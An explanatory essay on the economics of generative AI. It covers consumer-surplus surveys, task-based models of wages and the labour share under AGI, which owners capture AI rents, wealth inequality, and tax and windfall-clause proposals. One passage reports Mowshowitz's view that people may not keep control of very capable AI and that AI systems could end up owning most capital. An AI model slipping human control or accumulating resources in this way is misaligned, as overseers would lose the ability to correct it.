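Many people use chatbots for free, so what they pay says little about what they gain. Economists can instead ask how much money people would accept to give up a service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one random offer between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. The total is then:

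yearly consumer surplus = average monthly value × number of users × 12

| Period | Average value per user per month | Users | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer total of $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly. The total is equivalent to about 0.6% of American GDP, though GDP includes very little of it.

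Collis and Brynjolfsson published the 2024 figure of $97 billion in the Wall Street Journal and compared it with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the comparison. On that basis, consumers received 93% of the combined $104 billion.

Collis has presented the answers behind the $98, and adding up the area under the curve shows that the averages depend heavily on a minority of users.

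| Payment offered | Share who refuse, from the bottom to the top of the range | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $0–20 | 100% to 42.1% | $9.5 |
| $20–55 | 42.1% to 28.4% | $12.3 |
| $55–150 | 28.4% to 27.5% | $26.6 |
| $150–400 | 27.5% to 12.2% | $49.6 |
| Total | | $98.0 |

In the last range, an average of 19.85% of users refuse, which adds $49.6 (19.85% of $250) to the total. Half of the total therefore comes from the roughly one in four users who would turn down $150 to give up AI for a month. The median user would have accepted about $3. By March 2026 the median had risen to about $11, still less than a tenth of the average.

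The high answers may be exaggerated, because respondents didn't have to give up AI and received no money. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people demand is the right measure for something they already have, but the amount they would pay is closer to what a developer could charge. People who answer online surveys may also be unusually keen on technology.

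Other features of the method make the estimate too low. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500, and the calculation leaves out any value above that. Users might also require more than 12 times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month.

Almost half of the users surveyed in 2026 used AI for work, so some of the $172 billion benefit may also appear in their employers' productivity. Adding the two together would count that part twice.

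Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. The revenue figure is a forecast and may be too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in $17.7 billion that year, including sales to businesses. But even if American consumers had paid $30 billion, their $172 billion gain would still be 85% of the two amounts combined. So the conclusion that consumers gain more than they pay is much more reliable than any exact percentage, unless the high answers are badly wrong.

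The survey asked people about giving up every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $100 to do that might switch from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini without being paid, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of the main chatbots. A developer with no competitors could charge for much of what consumers now get free, so consumers' gain depends on having several good chatbots to choose from.

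## An economy in which AI can do nearly all work

Electricity and computers changed what people did at work, but businesses still needed workers, who still receive about two-thirds of national income. If AI could do nearly all work, businesses could buy machines instead of hiring people, and most of the money they now pay in wages could go to someone else. Past technologies offer little evidence about who would receive it, so economists use models to study this.

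### How the labour share changes

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In their model, output depends on a great many small tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share Φ (phi). Doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another, so Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. With that value, their production function simplifies to:

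output = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Here K is the amount of capital, including computers and robots, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The first term under the line belongs to capital and the second to labour. The share of income going to each is its term divided by the sum of the two.

The table assumes four units of capital per worker and sets A at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
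|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 98% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 64% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 42% | 2.0 |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 20% | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do more than about 55% of tasks, further automation lowers wages, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. At 80%, people are no longer scarcer than machines, so a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. The fall can be very sudden. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rose until machines could do about 83% of tasks, then dropped by about 85%.

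They also simulated four paths, starting from a labour share of 66%.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| AGI in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | None after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

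In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, a figure that follows directly from Korinek and Suh's assumptions. They assume that a unit of capital produces half its own value each year. Subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for savers' impatience leaves 36%, which they halve because people are reluctant to postpone spending. The 18% therefore illustrates what could happen if machines could build more machines without limit, and is a poor forecast.

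The burst scenario shows that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, faster automation raises wage growth until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Above 18% a year, automation outpaces the growth of capital, and wages collapse even though some tasks always remain for people.

Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given, while Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), treats it as a result of investment. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Growth can therefore accelerate, but the costs of expanding quickly, energy limits and slow progress on other tasks can restrain it. Users choose the model's settings, including whether workers whose tasks are automated find other tasks or leave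 work for good.

The GATE model can't show which companies would profit, because in it a single planner sets all investment to make consumers as well off as possible. Epoch AI designed it this way to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition, but competition has largely determined who profited from earlier technologies.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

The main counterargument is that a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on the Baumol effect to argue that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". People spend a growing share of their income on such tasks, and that money goes to whoever performs them.

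The production function above shows how much depends on the last tasks. Suppose machines can only ever do 80% of tasks, while capital per worker keeps growing.

| Capital per worker | Labour share, automation stops at 80% | Wage | Labour share, machines can do everything | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 40 | 71% | 13 | 2.4% | 1 |
| 400 | 96% | 23 | 0.2% | 1 |

Workers end up with nearly all the income if the last fifth of tasks is reserved for people, and almost none if it isn't. They get that income because their labor is scarce, so if production were instead limited by a machine that only one company could make, that company would collect it.

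Charles Jones has since developed this idea as a theory of "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if AI made some tasks unlimited and free. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% bigger. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over more than half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP. Output rises by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, but by 50% at 0.5 and more than 200% at 0.75.

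They also simulated growth. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their earlier trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops working at that point.

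Jones and Tonetti had to measure past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. This is shaky evidence, and halving ChatGPT's estimates greatly weakens their main findings. The low elasticity has better support. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that American firms can't easily replace workers with capital. But the machines in those studies could do only some tasks, so the results may not apply to machines that can do nearly everything.

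Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones expects this even though he thinks AI will keep improving very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

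The weak-links argument is more convincing about timing than about the final outcome. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the capital share can rise to 100%, fall to zero or stay near its present level, depending on the last few percent of tasks. In their slower case, the three paths look almost identical for the next 75 years, so we can tell very little from today's labour share about which path the economy is on.

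### Work that people keep

People might keep some jobs even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough such work for people.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) doubts that such jobs would preserve the labour share. He separates work that growth requires, such as producing energy and food, from work that people value but the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality. He argues that AI would eventually take over all the work that growth requires. People could keep doing the rest, but their pay would be capped, because employers would automate any job whose wage exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

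If the computing power needed to replace a designer costs $80,000 a year, the designer can earn at most that much, however large the economy becomes. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but as computing power grows, wages would become a negligible share of income.

That point may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ calculations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers match at most 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the brains of all eight billion people. But estimates of the brain's capacity are very uncertain, and a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

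### Which owners would gain

If wages shrink to a small part of income, the owners of machines, land and AI models receive the rest. Each group's share depends on what stays scarce.

Suppose a data centre runs AI that does work worth $50 billion a year, and the data centre costs $20 billion a year to run, including a normal return on the building and chips. That leaves a surplus of $30 billion a year.

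| What is scarce | Who receives the $30 billion |
|---|---|
| Chips | The chip maker, through higher prices |
| Sites with enough electricity | The owner of the site, through higher rent |
| The AI model | The developer that owns it |
| None of these | Customers, as competition lowers the price of the work to $20 billion |

If anyone can copy a good model, its developer can't claim the $30 billion. Chip makers collect much of it while chips are scarce, as Nvidia and TSMC do now. But people can build more chip factories, so Korinek and Suh expect computing power to eventually earn the same return as other capital. The adjustment could take a long time. Restrepo predicts that most income will go to owners of computing power. Much of that income would pay for the machines, so the owners' returns wouldn't necessarily be unusually high.

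When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income, growth eventually stops. Investors keep adding machines until another one earns only a normal return, so only the resource's owners still earn economic rent. Wages in this version peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

The 10% is an assumption. Trammell and Patel put the actual share of natural resources at about 5% of world income and see few signs that it is rising. They think it could stay low for a long time, but would approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually filled the planet. A landowner might therefore wait decades to get rich, and nobody knows which resources will run short first.

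### Whether automated research would widen a lead

The answer is very different if one developer has a much better model than everyone else. Today's leads last only months, but AI that does research could make them more valuable. A developer could use its best model to design a better one, then use that to design the next.

Faster AI progress could make the leading company's product more profitable even if its lead in time stayed the same. At the current pace, a competitor eight months behind the leader trails by about nine points on Epoch AI's index. If automated research made both companies progress five times as fast, the gap would be 47 points. Customers would probably pay much more to avoid a gap that large. The leader could spend the extra revenue on more chips and extend its lead beyond eight months.

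Korinek and Suh describe the conditions under which research speeds itself up across a whole economy. Let Γ (gamma) be the share of research tasks that machines can do. Let θ (theta) measure how past discoveries affect new ones, with a negative value meaning that discoveries get harder. Growth then keeps accelerating if:

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

If machines can do 60% of production tasks, they must also be able to do more than 40% of research tasks to meet the model's condition when θ is zero, and more than 80% when θ is −1. This version of the model leaves out weak links. Including them would make the condition much harder to meet.

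Several things could stop one AI developer from getting far ahead of the others. Ideas get harder to find, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. The leader always faces the harder problems, while its competitors can repeat discoveries that it has already shown to be possible. They can also hire its staff or train on its models' answers. Computing power limits research too, since a model that can suggest a thousand experiments a day still needs the chips to run them. Restrepo expects that once AI does all essential research, the growth of computing power will determine the pace of progress. Part of the gain from automated research would then go to chip makers.

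A developer that kept a large lead could earn more than any company in history, but competition from human workers would limit its prices. American workers earn about $22 trillion a year. A sole seller of AI that could do all of their work would have to charge less than they do, and displaced workers would accept lower pay to compete with it. Even so, an annual profit of $2.2 trillion, a tenth of workers' current earnings, would be more than eight times Nvidia's.

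A monopoly on AI would also slow the change. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that a single seller charges more for AI and so sells less of it. The workers AI replaces lose less than they would under competition, but the economy produces less.

### Trammell and Patel on inequality

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in a fully automated economy.

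They argue that capital has always needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, the rich can keep reinvesting without driving down their own returns, and nearly all income eventually goes to owners of capital.

Ownership is much more unequal than income. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and shares in public companies at over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Poorer people who own something mostly own homes, which would gain little from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies also stay private for years, so only large investors can buy in early.

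Differences in saving and investment returns would then compound. Suppose one family's wealth grows by 18% a year and another's by 10%, because the second spends more and has worse investments. After 50 years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would be 33 times what it was at the start. Today the second family's children could catch up by earning high salaries, but with full automation they couldn't. Poor countries would also lose their main advantage, since they have grown quickly by bringing modern equipment to workers who lacked it.

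Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They don't predict when full automation will arrive.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), the most detailed reply, argues that labour's share of income would approach zero only under extreme conditions. Either people would have to have no advantage in any task, or capital would have to keep growing forever. Investors will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many already exist. If new machines can't earn that much, capital stops growing, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%.

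This objection makes the extreme outcome less certain but doesn't rule it out. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, raising yearly depreciation from 10% to 30% lowers long-run growth from 18% to 8%, but capital still grows without limit. When a chip loses value because it is obsolete rather than worn out, the same money now buys a better one, which makes new investment more productive. Even a capital share of 80% would be a huge change.

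Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers require a certain after-tax return, they respond to the tax by investing less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. This is a strong objection to the tax during the transition, but not once wages are almost nothing, which is the situation Trammell and Patel designed the tax for.

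Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds the assumptions implausible. He doubts that people would keep control of such capable AI, or that governments would respect today's property claims indefinitely. He expects AI systems would end up with most of the capital if the law let them own property. He also thinks extreme wealth inequality might matter little if a very small tax could make everyone rich, although he agrees that great wealth can buy political power.

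### What governments could tax

Governments depend heavily on taxing work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in richer countries. When AI replaces that person, the money becomes company profits or higher share prices, which governments tax much less.

Wossnig's simulation treats the profit of AI developers as a rent that can easily move abroad. If a British insurer replaces staff with an American model and pays $100 million a year for it, the insurer deducts that payment as a cost, so Britain's tax on company profits misses it. A tax on robots misses it too, because the insurer is paying to use a model. Britain could collect $10 million with a 10% charge on the payment as it leaves the country, or with a similar tax on the developer's British sales.

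The best tax therefore depends on where the owners live. Many of them live in the United States, which can use progressive income and wealth taxes to share the gains. A country that imports AI can't tax the wealth of foreign owners, and in Wossnig's simulation foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. That result depends on his assumption that AI rent is a constant eighth of output, far more than model developers earn today.

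In 2026, several Americans proposed taxes on the use of AI. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge on each token, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from models. Wossnig reports three objections to Cuban's version. Developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without reducing the work the models do. The price of a token also falls so fast that a fixed charge would soon be far too high. Finally, a tax on American developers would favour foreign ones. A levy on revenue would avoid the first two problems.

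Jackson and Kanik find that the best tax also depends on competition and on how far the transition has gone. In their model, AI replaces some workers, such as routine coders, while the engineers who build it earn more. If developers compete, they make no excess profit to tax, so the government has to tax the engineers to compensate the coders. The tax rate needed to keep the coders as well off as before first rises, then falls once the economy has grown so much that a small tax is enough. If the coders are instead to get an equal share of the gains, the rate has to keep rising.

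With a single developer, the government can tax its profit. Early on, that profit is too small to cover the coders' losses, so the government also has to tax the engineers. Later the profit tax alone is enough. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much however high their taxes are, which makes taxing engineers look better than it would be in practice. They also assume that building AI always requires people, so their model describes the transition better than an economy in which AI does everything.

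The remaining options each have a weakness when wages are almost gone:

- **Land and natural resources** can't move abroad, but a tax on them can't raise more than they earn, which is now about 5% of income.
- **Capital** earns far more, but it can move. Trammell and Patel point out that if capital doubles every year, investors could put twice as much in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year, just by redirecting new investment.
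- **Consumption** is harder to move. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on spending, shared out equally, would not discourage saving. It would support people without wages, but ownership could still become ever more concentrated.

### Windfall clauses and public funds

Some proposals would decide how to divide the gains from AI before anyone knows who will receive them. In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large relative to the world economy.

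A threshold of 1% of world output would now be roughly $1.2 trillion a year, more than four times what Nvidia earns. A company that made $2 trillion and had promised half of everything above the threshold would give away $400 billion. Signing costs a company little today, because such profits are unlikely, and might win it some public trust. The main difficulty is enforcement, because the promise would come due just when the company had the most money and power to escape it, for instance by moving profits to a firm that hadn't signed. OpenAI capped investors' returns for a similar purpose, but removed the cap after six years, before it had ever applied.

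A public fund would instead own shares in AI companies or in the whole stock market and pay the returns to citizens. It wouldn't rely on a company's promise, and it would give people without savings a share of capital income. Its main difficulty is that share prices already reflect the large profits investors expect, so a government that buys now could lose money if those profits don't arrive. A tenth of Anthropic would have cost about $150 billion at its listing price. If Anthropic then earned the $97 billion a year that seems necessary to justify this price, the government's tenth would come to less than $30 a year for each American. A government could demand shares without paying for them, but that would be a tax on the owners, and future investors might go elsewhere.
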